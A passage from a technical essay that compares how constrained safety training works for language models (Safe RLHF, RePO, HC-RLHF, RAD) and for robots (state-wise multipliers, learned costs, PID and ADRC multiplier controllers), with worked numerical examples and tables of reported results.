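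| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF rows show how low scores can compensate for high ones in an average. On Llama, the average is −6.92, far below zero, yet 23% of responses score above zero. Llama also gives the better comparison of the methods, because Peng and colleagues trained all the Llama models themselves, whereas for Alpaca they used models the other groups had released.

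RePO didn't reduce the average reward on either model, which is surprising for a stricter constraint. A plausible reason is that Safe RLHF still rewards an already safe response for becoming safer, which may make it less useful, while RePO rewards it only for becoming more helpful. SACPO increased the reward more on Llama, but the resulting model was unsafe almost half the time.

RePO still doesn't make every response safe. Because λ has a maximum, training can favor a harmful response if its reward is high enough, and the cost model scored 4% to 9% of responses above zero after training. The 96.08% figure comes from the same cost model that supplied the training signal. GPT-4, an outside judge, rated only 72.03% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's responses safe. Its test used mostly different prompts, which were probably harder, since the untrained model also did worse on them, so the cost model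 doesn't explain the whole 24-point gap.

A per-response constraint also depends more on individual scores than a constraint on the average does. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* notes that a cost model trained on comparisons can give a positive score to a response that people labelled safe, because it was slightly more harmful than another safe response. Such errors partly cancel in an average, but under RePO each one penalizes the model for a safe answer.

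### A separate multiplier for each state

Robot researchers turned "every case" into an average in much the same way. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a function h that is positive in unsafe states. It gives each step a cost of 1 if h is positive and 0 otherwise, then adds up the discounted costs from a given starting state onwards. The sum is zero only if the robot never enters an unsafe state, for the same reason that RePO's average is zero only if no response is harmful.

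But they then require this sum to be zero from every starting state, which creates a separate constraint for each one. A single λ weights the penalty equally in every state. According to Zhang and colleagues, this usually makes the robot too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. A state-wise method trains a second neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a multiplier for it. The penalty for a risky move can then be high beside a hazard and zero on an open floor.

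Such networks are hard to train. Raising the multiplier near a hazard tends to raise it in neighbouring safe states too, and the network can lose a valid penalty after the robot stops visiting a dangerous area. Feasible actor-critic, an earlier method of this kind, oscillated noticeably during training. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, and train the network to match a calculated target for each multiplier. They report better safety and higher return than earlier methods. Their proof that the multipliers converge assumes that the return is concave in the policy, the safety function is convex in it, and the networks can represent the solution exactly.

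In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) call state-wise constraints among the most common in real applications and among the most difficult to enforce. The language-model counterpart would be a multiplier that depends on the prompt, high for a question about explosives and zero for one about bread. RePO and the two other repairs described below each use one λ for all prompts. A prompt-dependent λ could stop safe answers to harmless prompts from offsetting unsafe answers to dangerous ones, but it would probably have the same trouble with neighbouring prompts, since many harmless questions are worded like harmful ones.

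### Being more certain about the average

Another problem with an average constraint is that researchers can only estimate the average from a sample. Safe RLHF has no procedure for deciding whether the estimate is good enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, a method that includes one.

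They first set aside some prompts for a final test. On the rest, they train the model with the constraint

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ cost limit.

K depends on the chosen confidence level and the sample sizes. The algorithm makes K larger than the final test would require, because a model that has trained repeatedly on the same prompts tends to look better on those prompts than it is. It then runs the finished model on the held-out prompts and uses Student's t-test to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm accepts the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might keep the old model.

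If δ is 0.1, the chance that this procedure accepts a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most 10%. This 10% is the risk of being misled by an unrepresentative sample, not a limit on the share of harmful responses. In the earlier example, 90% of scores are −5 and 10% are +10, so the standard deviation is 4.5. On 4,000 held-out responses, the upper bound would be about −3.5 + 1.28 × 4.5/√4,000, or −3.41. The model would pass a test at −3, and we could be confident that its average is below that limit, even though one in ten of its responses is harmful.

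The training constraint does discourage such a wide spread of scores. If K were fixed at 3 and the cost limit were zero, the constraint would guarantee, by Cantelli's inequality (a one-sided version of Chebyshev's), that no more than 10% of responses score above zero. But K is meant to bound the average, so it shrinks as the number of samples grows, and the formal guarantee comes only from the final test.

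In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a limit of zero and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the constraint. A method that failed 10% of the time would have no failures in 30 trials only about 4% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence for the guarantee. However, every model passed its final test, so the trials include no case of the algorithm rejecting one. In a separate experiment with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12.

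HC-RLHF didn't seem to reduce helpfulness either. On 100 test prompts with a Llama model, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF by 55% to 30% on helpfulness and by 46% to 29% on harmlessness, and the rest were ties. A tighter constraint can't raise the highest reward available, so the gain in helpfulness probably comes from another difference in training.

The score is harder to interpret than in Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues used people's safe and harmful labels to set zero as the boundary between the two. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between responses. Adding 5 to every score would leave those comparisons unchanged, so a limit of zero doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm. The guarantee assumes that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as in training, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may reword harmful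 requests to avoid detection.

In control, tightening an average can achieve much more. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a chance constraint on staying in safe states with a constraint on the average probability of being safe at each step. Meeting the average constraint is necessary but not sufficient for meeting the original one. A robot that is unsafe in 1% of its steps could be unsafe at some point in every 1,000-step episode. The paper therefore adds slack to make the average constraint stricter. If the robot is unsafe in only 0.001% of steps on average, the chance of any unsafe step in an episode is at most 1%. This works because the probability of being unsafe can't be negative, so no step can make up for another. When scores can be negative, tightening the limit gives no useful bound of this kind until the limit approaches the lowest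 score the cost model can give.

### Constraining the worst responses

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole range of a model's costs with that of a reference model. If each model's responses are sorted from lowest cost to highest, first-order stochastic dominance means that the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference's at every position. Its worst 1% of responses must then be no worse than the reference's worst 1%, and very safe responses elsewhere can't compensate. This guarantee is only relative to the reference model. In the paper's experiments, 45% of the reference model's responses were unsafe by the cost model's score, so a trained model could satisfy dominance and still be unsafe very often.

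Dominance is also difficult to optimise, so their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), instead adds up the improvements over the reference at all positions and requires the total to reach a target, κ. To make this total smooth enough to train on, they treat it as the work of turning one distribution of costs into another (optimal transport) and approximate the solution.

The substitute leaves out any position where the new model is worse. Suppose all the reference's responses have a cost of 0, while 90% of the new model's have a cost of −12 and the rest +20. The improvements add up to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which meets the κ of 10 in the experiments, although the worst tenth of responses has become much more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues say that their measure doesn't by itself certify dominance. With all positions weighted equally, RAD's constraint is looser than the corresponding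 limit on the average. The fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, so any policy whose average falls by κ also satisfies RAD. The policy in the example satisfies RAD with a fall of only 8.8. The researchers expect the deteriorations to approach zero as training proceeds, but the constraint doesn't require this.

RAD is more distinctive when the positions have different weights. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth corresponds to CVaR. An exponential weighting makes the worst position count about twenty times as much as the best. A third weighting concentrates on positions near the 90th percentile. The paper tests seven weightings on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows these three and the equal weighting, with results averaged over three seeds.

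| Method | Safe, by cost model | HarmBench, wins–losses against Safe RLHF | Reward against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0%–39.8% | Similar |
| RAD, near the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6%–31.8% | Lower |
| RAD, worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6%–24.9% | Lower |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0%–19.9% | Similar |

GPT-4o mini judged which of two responses was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The paper says that RAD consistently produces more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but its results don't support this for equal weights or for the weighting near the 90th percentile. The evidence is better for weightings that emphasise the whole tail. The CVaR version improved the worst cases, reducing unsafe responses from 7% to 3%, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and it lost some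 helpfulness. The exponential version came close to the same safety without a clear loss of helpfulness, so it looks like the better compromise.

The methods in these comparisons differ in more than the constraint. The Safe RLHF runs used a critic, a second network that estimates how good a response will be, while RAD used a simpler policy-gradient method without one. The shares of safe responses were also measured with the cost model that guided training, so the HarmBench results are more informative about harm. On HarmBench, RAD's advantage is small, with about half of the comparisons ending in ties for both the CVaR and exponential versions.

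A similar trade-off appears in robotics. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' tests, an algorithm called WCSAC, which constrains the CVaR of the cost, broke the limit less often than ordinary Lagrangian methods but earned much less reward. Their own algorithm, CDMPO, uses a critic that predicts a distribution of long-term costs instead of a single number. It kept most test episodes within the limit while earning competitive reward, but it constrains only the mean of that distribution. Much of its caution comes from a separate step, in which the robot chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost from several candidates. Raising the number of candidates from one to ten reduced violations during training from 109 to 60, and a loss term that favours cautious actions reduced them to 20.

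## Where the cost signal comes from

A constraint, however strict, limits only the cost that the training algorithm receives. Safety Gym computes that cost with a few lines of code that check positions and contacts. Safe RLHF predicts it with a network of about 7 billion parameters trained on crowdworkers' judgments.

### A cost at every step and a score at the last token

A Safety Gym robot receives a cost at every time step, along with its reward and next observation. The simulator has the exact position of every object, so it detects contacts without error. But Ray and colleagues decided which contacts incur a cost. In the easier version of the circle-reaching task, hitting the one vase on the floor incurs no cost, while in the harder version, touching an identical vase incurs a cost of 1.

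In Safe RLHF, the cost arrives only at the last token, as one score for the whole response. Suppose a 300-token answer about a medicine is harmless except for a dangerous dose at token 180. The penalty arrives 120 tokens later and doesn't identify the dose. PPO deals with this by training a critic, here a network that predicts the final cost from the text so far. If the predicted cost rises sharply when the dose appears, PPO mainly lowers the probability of the dose. But the critic learns only from whole-response scores, so early in training the penalty also falls on harmless words.

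Cost signals can be delayed for robots too, but a robot that hits three vases at different times gets a separate signal for each. A language model that writes an answer with three harmful sentences gets one number for the whole answer. Scoring the whole answer does let the cost model take context into account. For example, a fake email from a bank is harmful when used for phishing but useful as a labelled example in a security course, and no single token distinguishes the two.

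Each token does carry a KL charge, and Dai and colleagues put half of it in the reward and half in the cost. They then divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, which gives

(R − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

As a result, the pull towards the reference model keeps the same weight however large λ becomes, and the cost that PPO uses isn't purely a measure of harm. The updates to λ, however, use only the cost model's scores.

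### How the cost model learns, and what zero means

To build the cost model, Dai and colleagues take LLaMA-7B and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt. Crowdworkers have marked which answer is more harmful and whether each one is safe. If y₁ is the more harmful answer and y₂ the less harmful one, the loss for the pair is

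−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function and s is +1 for an answer that people labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled safe. The first term gets smaller as the more harmful answer's score rises above the other's. The second and third get smaller as harmful answers move above zero and safe ones below it.

Suppose the harmful answer scores 2 and the safe one −1. The comparison term is 0.05, and the two label terms are 0.13 and 0.31. If we add 5 to both scores, the comparison term stays at 0.05 because the gap is still 3. But the safe answer now scores 4, and its label term rises from 0.31 to 4.02. Only the labels prevent this kind of shift. HC-RLHF's cost model was trained without them, so its limit of zero had no fixed meaning.

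Because people compare only answers to the same prompt, the scores can be off by a different unknown constant for each prompt. The comparison loss would stay the same if the model added 5 to the score of every answer about chemistry and subtracted 5 from the score of every answer about cooking. The average score over prompts would then depend partly on how many people asked about cooking. In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared score, which discourages large shifts. But the penalty pulls scores towards zero whether or not the answers are safe, so it can't replace the labels.

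Dai and colleagues explain the label terms by imagining an answer with a score of zero, on the boundary between safe and harmful. Labelling an answer harmful then means judging it worse than this imaginary one, so every label is also a comparison.

There is some evidence that the cost model's zero is a sensible boundary between safe and unsafe answers in general, though the model can still put a particular answer on the wrong side. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of individual answers, with grades of 3 or lower counting as unsafe. The cost model's zero fell between grades 3 and 4.

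### Accuracy and disagreement

The table shows how Dai and colleagues' models performed on test data. The last column shows results for separate models that they trained on data from all three rounds and used only for evaluation.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model: which answer is more harmful | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model: safe or harmful | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
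| Reward model: which answer is more helpful | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |

The cost models' accuracy at classifying answers as safe or harmful dropped after the first round, when red-teaming began. Answers to prompts that had led the policy to give harmful answers are probably harder to classify. The test data also changed between rounds, so the drop doesn't show that the later cost models were worse.

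The labels used to measure the cost model's three-in-four ranking accuracy are noisy. Crowdworkers agreed on safety 66.53% of the time, when guessing between two answers would give 50%. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each worker finds it independently with probability p. Two workers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.665 when p is about 0.79. Even a perfect cost model would then match a given worker's choice only about 79% of the time. This estimate is rough because some comparisons are much harder than others, but it suggests that much of the measured error comes from the labels, so a larger network would not remove it.

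Better labelling can help. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues report agreement of 82% to 88% between crowdworkers, quality inspectors, the project manager, researchers and GPT-4. However, the annotators saw a suggested label and analysis from GPT-4 before they decided, which may partly explain the agreement.

An accuracy of 86% also becomes less reassuring as training makes harmful answers rarer. For example, a cost model might correctly classify 86% of harmful answers and 86% of safe ones. If half of 1,000 answers are harmful, it gives positive scores to 430 harmful answers and 70 safe ones. If only 50 are harmful, it gives positive scores to 43 harmful answers and 133 safe ones. Most of the answers it penalizes are then safe, even though the cost model hasn't changed.

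### Why a plain classifier did worse

The limit depends on the boundary between safe and harmful, which a safety classifier is also trained to find. Dai and colleagues tried using such a classifier's raw output score as the cost. The policy became more harmless, but much less so than with the full cost model, according to GPT-4's comparisons.

The paper's explanation is that comparisons show the policy which answer is less harmful even when both are harmful, so it can improve before it can produce a safe one. A classifier can be equally sure that an insult and a recipe for a bomb are harmful, so its score measures confidence more than severity. This was one experiment with one starting model, but the explanation is plausible.

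Safety Gym gives a cost of 0 or 1 at each step, which is as coarse as a classifier's label, but this works because the costs are summed over 1,000 steps per episode. A robot that spends 60 steps in danger has a higher total cost than one that spends 20. When a language model gives one response per episode, there is only one score, so that score has to reflect severity.

### The 2019 conjecture about learned costs

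In 2019 Ray and colleagues conjectured that costs learned from people would transfer between tasks better than learned rewards. They noted that a reward learned for assembling widgets may be of little use for assembling doodads.

Later work on robots supports the claim that costs can be learned. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) trained a cost function on feedback about stretches of behaviour. An evaluator marks a stretch unsafe if the robot did anything unsafe during it. The label doesn't identify which step was unsafe, just as a single score for a whole response doesn't identify which part was at fault. If the model assigns each step a probability of being safe, the probability that the whole stretch is safe is the product of those probabilities. Even at 99% per step, a 1,000-step episode has a 0.004% chance of being entirely safe, and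 numbers this small make training unstable.

One solution is to give every step the label of its stretch and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. A harmless step in the same stretch as a collision is wrongly labeled unsafe, but similar steps usually appear in safe stretches too, so with enough data the classifier can learn that they are harmless. Unsafe steps never get a safe label. If the feedback is correct and covers every state, the ideal classifier can overestimate the cost but never underestimate it, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. Safe RLHF has no such guarantee, because its cost model can give a harmful answer a negative score.

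The learned costs worked fairly well. With the Point robot on Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task (reaching a circle) and a cost limit of 40, Chirra and colleagues got an average return of 24.7 and a true cost of 35.1. The best run with the known cost had a return of 26.2 and a cost of 34.2. They needed a label for every step on this task because contacts with small obstacles are brief. On a task where one label covered a whole episode, the return was 36.4 with the learned cost and 45.3 with the known cost, and the robot was unsafe in 1.9% and 0.4% of steps, respectively. A script based on the true cost supplied all the feedback, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when the people giving feedback disagree.

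There is also good evidence that learned costs transfer between robots. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost from the Point robot and used it to train the four-legged Doggo on the same task. Doggo's return was 1.20 and its cost 37.3 with the learned cost, against 1.45 and 40.9 with the true cost. They had left the robot's speed and acceleration out of the cost function's inputs to make this transfer possible. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), constraints learned from a four-legged Ant robot transferred to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a Point robot with its own reward for moving in a circle. Constraints from the two baseline methods forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraints. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats these transfers with a different method, and motivates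 them with the example of traffic rules, which apply to every vehicle on the road.

Transfer between tasks is closer to the example of widgets and doodads. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) tested it in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, using the Point and Car robots on the Goal and Push tasks. They trained an expert with the true cost, recorded its behaviour, and fitted a decision tree to the speeds, accelerations and distances to hazards in the recordings. Anything outside those ranges received a cost of 1. The table shows the results of training a Point robot with PPO-Lagrangian on rules from each source.

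| Source of the rules | Reward on Goal | True cost on Goal | Reward on Push | True cost on Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point on Goal | 13.9 | 27.9 | 0.6 | 54.5 |
| Car on Goal | 12.2 | 41.0 | 0.9 | 50.3 |
| Point on Push | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Car on Push | 0.1 | 13.9 | 0.5 | 25.7 |

The rules transferred badly between tasks, although the robot had to avoid the same kind of hazard in both. Rules from Goal doubled the cost on Push, and rules from Push left the robot with almost no reward on Goal. Transferring rules between robots did less harm, but it still worsened results. The Car's rules raised the Point robot's cost on Goal from 27.9 to 41.0, and the Point robot's rules cut the Car's reward on Goal from 15.1 to 4.9.

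I think this result counts mostly against learning constraints from demonstrations, and less against the conjecture. The method forbids whatever the expert didn't do, but an expert avoids some actions because they are dangerous and others because they don't help with the task. The safety rules learned for Push therefore include habits specific to pushing a box. The experts were also poor at Push, with rewards below 1 even under the true cost. A cost based on direct labels of harm shouldn't confuse task habits with safety, but Chirra and colleagues tested their label-based cost only on the task it was learned from.

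Other researchers have tried to separate the task from the constraint. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) infers a task reward and a task-independent constraint together, so that a robot can reuse the constraint with new objects. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), penalties learned in one grid world helped an agent learn faster and perform better in a rearranged one, though the agent also received 50 new demonstrations.

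Rewards don't transfer easily either. Many different rewards can explain the same expert's behaviour, and they may favour different actions once the environment changes. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that demonstrations from two experts in sufficiently different environments are enough to recover a reward that transfers. As Baert and colleagues note, constraints have the same ambiguity. Neither they nor Chirra and colleagues moved a learned reward and a learned cost between the same two tasks, so their results don't show which transfers better.

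Using one cost model to score different language models' answers is like keeping the same cost signal when changing the robot. This is easier than in robotics because every language model outputs text. Ji and colleagues used their reward and cost models to score answers from several models outside the training data, and the resulting ranking closely matched people's preferences.

### Separating learned costs from language

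In Safety Gym, the cost is given and the policy is a small robot controller, while in Safe RLHF, the cost is learned and the policy is a language model. Experiments that change only the cost or only the policy help show which one causes a difficulty.

| | Cost that a program can check | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot policy trained from scratch | Safety Gym | Lou and colleagues; Chirra and colleagues; Baert and colleagues |
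| Large pretrained model | SafeVLA; *LACONIC* | Safe RLHF |

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave agents safety rules in ordinary English. A program uses templates to describe the agent's situation in words. GPT-3.5 shortens the rule, and a smaller language model turns the rule and the description into vectors. If the two vectors are similar enough, the predicted cost for that step is 1. PPO-Lagrangian then uses the prediction as it would use a cost from the simulator.

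On one layout of a grid world with lava, water and grass, 89.8% of the predicted violations were real, and the predictor caught 98.0% of all violations. If those rates held throughout training, a predicted cost of 25 would mean about 23 real violations. The errors therefore make the agent slightly too careful. On some tasks, Lou and colleagues did get safer policies with the predicted cost than with the true cost, using the same algorithm.

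A bad predictor is much more harmful. When Lou and colleagues replaced the smaller language model with a simpler network, the cost predictions became very poor and training collapsed. With the true cost, the agent trained well and could follow the rules using the same simple network, so the failure came from the predicted cost.

The wording of the rules caused a separate problem, even for an agent that only walks around a grid. Without GPT-3.5 to shorten the rules, violations on another layout rose from 3.2 to 6.8 per episode. The templates, however, gave the predictor an accurate description of the scene, which a real robot's camera would not.

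SafeVLA, by contrast, is a large pretrained model with a cost that a program can check. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the SafeVLA researchers define safety predicates, conditions that are either true or false of the robot's behaviour. They provoke unsafe behaviour, build costs from the predicates, and set a separate limit for each cost. A policy can therefore take instructions in words and still have a cost nearly as definite as Safety Gym's.

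Newer methods for such robots give up some of that certainty to avoid writing or labelling every cost. *ShieldVLA* uses a vision-language model to score safety against a written rubric, because step-by-step safety labels are scarce for camera images. *SafeDojo* predicts the risk of collision from the internal state of its learned world model. Both also change the training method, so comparing them with SafeVLA doesn't isolate the effect of learning the cost.

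Some costs for text are also exact. *LACONIC* (2026) trains a reasoning model to solve problems with at most B tokens on average. The cost is the length of the answer, and the multiplier works as in Safety Gym. Short answers can offset long ones, as very safe answers can offset harmful ones in Safe RLHF. Here the offsetting is intended, because a token uses about the same computing power wherever the model generates it, and an olympiad problem needs more tokens than simple arithmetic. The measured cost also closely tracks what people care about, which is how much time and computing power the model uses.

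*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) swaps the objective and the constraint by minimizing answer length while keeping the expected reward above a threshold. It grades the answers with fixed rules. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) prepares models for a strict token limit at test time instead of an average one. A limit on an agent's permissions could be just as easy to check. For example, if an assistant must not delete files outside one folder, a log can record each violation when it happens, without a cost model.

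### Which difficulties come from where

Learning the cost introduces false alarms and missed violations, as Lou and colleagues found with agents moving around a grid. Counting tokens avoids these errors. A learned cost can also go wrong when the policy changes and reaches situations that the labels didn't cover. Chirra and colleagues dealt with this by asking for feedback whenever the robot's behaviour included enough new states, which took about 1,950 queries in one set of tests. Dai and colleagues collected new labels and trained a new cost model in every round.

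The missing zero comes from learning the cost from comparisons. Chirra and colleagues avoided it by asking only whether behaviour was safe. The late signal comes from giving a long piece of behaviour a single label, and the same problem arises with robots when an evaluator labels whole episodes. Labelling every step is a practical solution for robots, but it is less useful for text because the harm in an answer often depends on how its sentences fit together.

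A learned cost is harder to check for text than for a simulated robot, and more data can't fully solve this problem. Researchers can compare a robot's learned cost with the simulator at every step, as Chirra and colleagues did, and see exactly where it is wrong. Dai and colleagues could check their cost model for harmful text only against more human judgments, which often conflict.

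## How the multiplier moves during training

After each batch of experience, primal–dual training uses the measured cost to set a new penalty weight. The standard rule is

λ ← (λ + η(J_C − d))₊,

where J_C is the batch's average cost, η is a step size, and the subscript means that λ can't go below zero. Under this rule, both λ and the cost often swing up and down instead of settling. Robot researchers traced the swings to the rule itself and borrowed a remedy from control engineering. Safe RLHF uses a variant of the rule that is slow to react in some conditions and explosive in others.

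### Why the multiplier reacts late

With η = 0.01 and a cost limit of 25, a cost of 45 adds 0.2 to λ and a cost of 15 subtracts 0.1. So λ is a running total of past violations, and control engineers call this way of adjusting it integral control.

Because λ is a running total, it lags behind the cost. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost swings between 5 and 45 every 40 updates. λ rises while the cost is above 25, so it peaks when the cost falls back to 25, ten updates after the cost was at its worst. The robot is now safe enough, but the penalty is at its highest and keeps pushing the cost down. The robot becomes too cautious and λ falls, reaching its lowest point as the cost rises past 25 again.

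Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found this quarter-cycle lag in DoggoButton1, the Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons. The cost and λ oscillated throughout training. They saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. Ji and colleagues also saw oscillation in Safety-Gymnasium, where PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training than CPO did both far above the limit and far below it.

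John Platt and Alan Barr had explained the swings in 1988, in an analysis that Stooke and colleagues restate. Let x be the parameters of the policy, f(x) the quantity to minimise (here, minus the return) and g(x) the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. If x follows the gradient of the Lagrangian and λ changes at the rate αg(x), then

ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)∇g(x) = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g,

where one dot means a rate of change and two dots an acceleration. This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which pulls the policy back towards the limit, and A is the friction. If A is positive definite, meaning that there is friction in every direction, the policy converges to a solution that meets the constraint, but it may swing back and forth on the way.

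In one dimension, let x be the excess cost, so that ∇g = 1, and suppose the friction is 0.2 and α is 0.25. Each full swing then takes about 13 units of time and is 28% as large as the one before. A spring like this oscillates whenever the square of the friction is less than 4α. Here the square of the friction is 0.04 and 4α is 1, so the friction would have to be five times stronger to stop the oscillation.

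A smaller α also reduces oscillation in this example, but λ then takes longer to rise. Many convergence proofs assume that λ moves more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that the policy may then break the limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

### Adding proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues replaced the running total with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. At each update, it sets

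λ = (K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)₊.

Δ is the current excess, J_C − d. I is the running total of Δ, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the recent rise in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen. The three K's are gains that people choose. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard method.

The proportional term makes λ respond to the present violation as well as past ones. The table shows an invented example of overshoot with a limit of 25, K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.05.

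| Cost | Running total I | λ from the integral term alone | λ with the proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, at its worst | 60 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 25, back at the limit | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15, below the limit | 90 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With the integral term alone, the penalty is still growing while the robot improves. Adding the proportional term makes the penalty high when the cost is high and lets it fall as the cost falls. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds β∇g∇gᵀ to the friction, where β is the term's strength. In the one-dimensional example, β = 0.8 raises the friction from 0.2 to 1.0, just enough to stop the oscillation.

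The derivative term can raise λ before the robot violates its limit. If the cost rises from 10 to 20, the robot is still within its limit of 25, but a K_D of 0.1 adds 1 to λ. The term ignores decreases in cost, so it never discourages the robot from becoming safer. The integral term is still needed because the other two are zero when the cost stays at the limit, and only the running total can then hold λ at the value that keeps the cost there.

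Batch costs are noisy, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms and measured the rise in cost over 15 updates. They also divided the policy's objective by 1 + λ, as Safe RLHF later did, so that a large λ wouldn't make the steps too large.

"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" reports training runs on DoggoButton1 with cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. When the multiplier's update used an integral gain of K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, both the cost and the return oscillated. Adding a proportional gain of K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits.

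Making the integral term faster isn't enough. In DoggoGoal2, where the same robot walks to targets through denser clutter, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared as Stooke and colleagues raised K_I, but the return fell too. Results from DoggoButton1 suggested why. With K_I = 0.1, λ jumped between extremes from one update to the next, so the robot learned almost entirely from the reward at one moment and almost entirely from the cost at another. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the robot could learn its task at every update.

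They also totaled the constraint violations over whole training runs in four environments, covering all three robots. Proportional control reduced the total in every environment for K_I below 0.1. On DoggoGoal2, proportional control reached combinations of high return and low total violation that the standard method didn't reach at any K_I they tried. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1. In another test, they raised PointGoal1's limit from 10 to 35 partway through training, and derivative control made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit.

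### When the reward changes scale

The right value of λ depends on the units of the reward. If every reward becomes ten times larger, the best policy stays the same, but λ has to be ten times larger to balance the reward. A controller with unchanged gains then behaves as if its gains were ten times smaller.

Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio

‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖,

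the size of the reward gradient relative to that of the cost gradient. At λ = 1, reward and cost then pull on the policy equally hard, whatever their units. They tested the correction on PointGoal1 with rewards at a tenth, one and ten times their normal size. Without it, the three training curves differed dramatically. With it, they were nearly identical.

This problem should be common in language-model training, because a reward model's scale depends on its training data. The model learns larger score gaps between responses when labellers agree, and smaller gaps when their choices are noisy. Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models in each round of Safe RLHF, so the appropriate λ could change between rounds even if people's views of helpfulness and harm didn't. Their update to λ doesn't correct for scale.

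### Newer controllers for robots

PID control has had mixed results since 2020. In Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues found that it spent less of its training far above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian did. But in their final results, it was within the limit on only 9 of 20 navigation tasks, compared with 14 for PPO-Lagrangian. It was within the limit on all six speed-limit tasks. Smoother training evidently doesn't guarantee a safe final policy, at least when one set of gains is used across many tasks.

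*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to try to make the gains easier to choose. ADRC treats everything it can't predict about the cost, including noise and changes in the policy, as a single disturbance. It estimates this disturbance from recent costs and adjusts λ to cancel it.

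ADRC also gives the controller a target that starts at the robot's current cost and moves smoothly down to the final limit. For example, if the cost starts at a steady 85, the limit is 25 and the speed setting is 0.1 per update, the target is about 49 after 20 updates and 27 after 50. This avoids a large initial error, which would make λ rise sharply.

The table shows how often each method exceeded the limit during training with PPO, and the average cost in brackets.

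| Task | Standard multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush | 68% (43.4) | 62% (33.7) | 42% (29.2) |
| RacecarGoal | 81% (54.2) | 72% (49.0) | 47% (30.1) |

These are large improvements, though the ADRC robots still broke the limit in more than 40% of training. With TD3, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, that share fell only from 75% to 71% on RacecarGoal.

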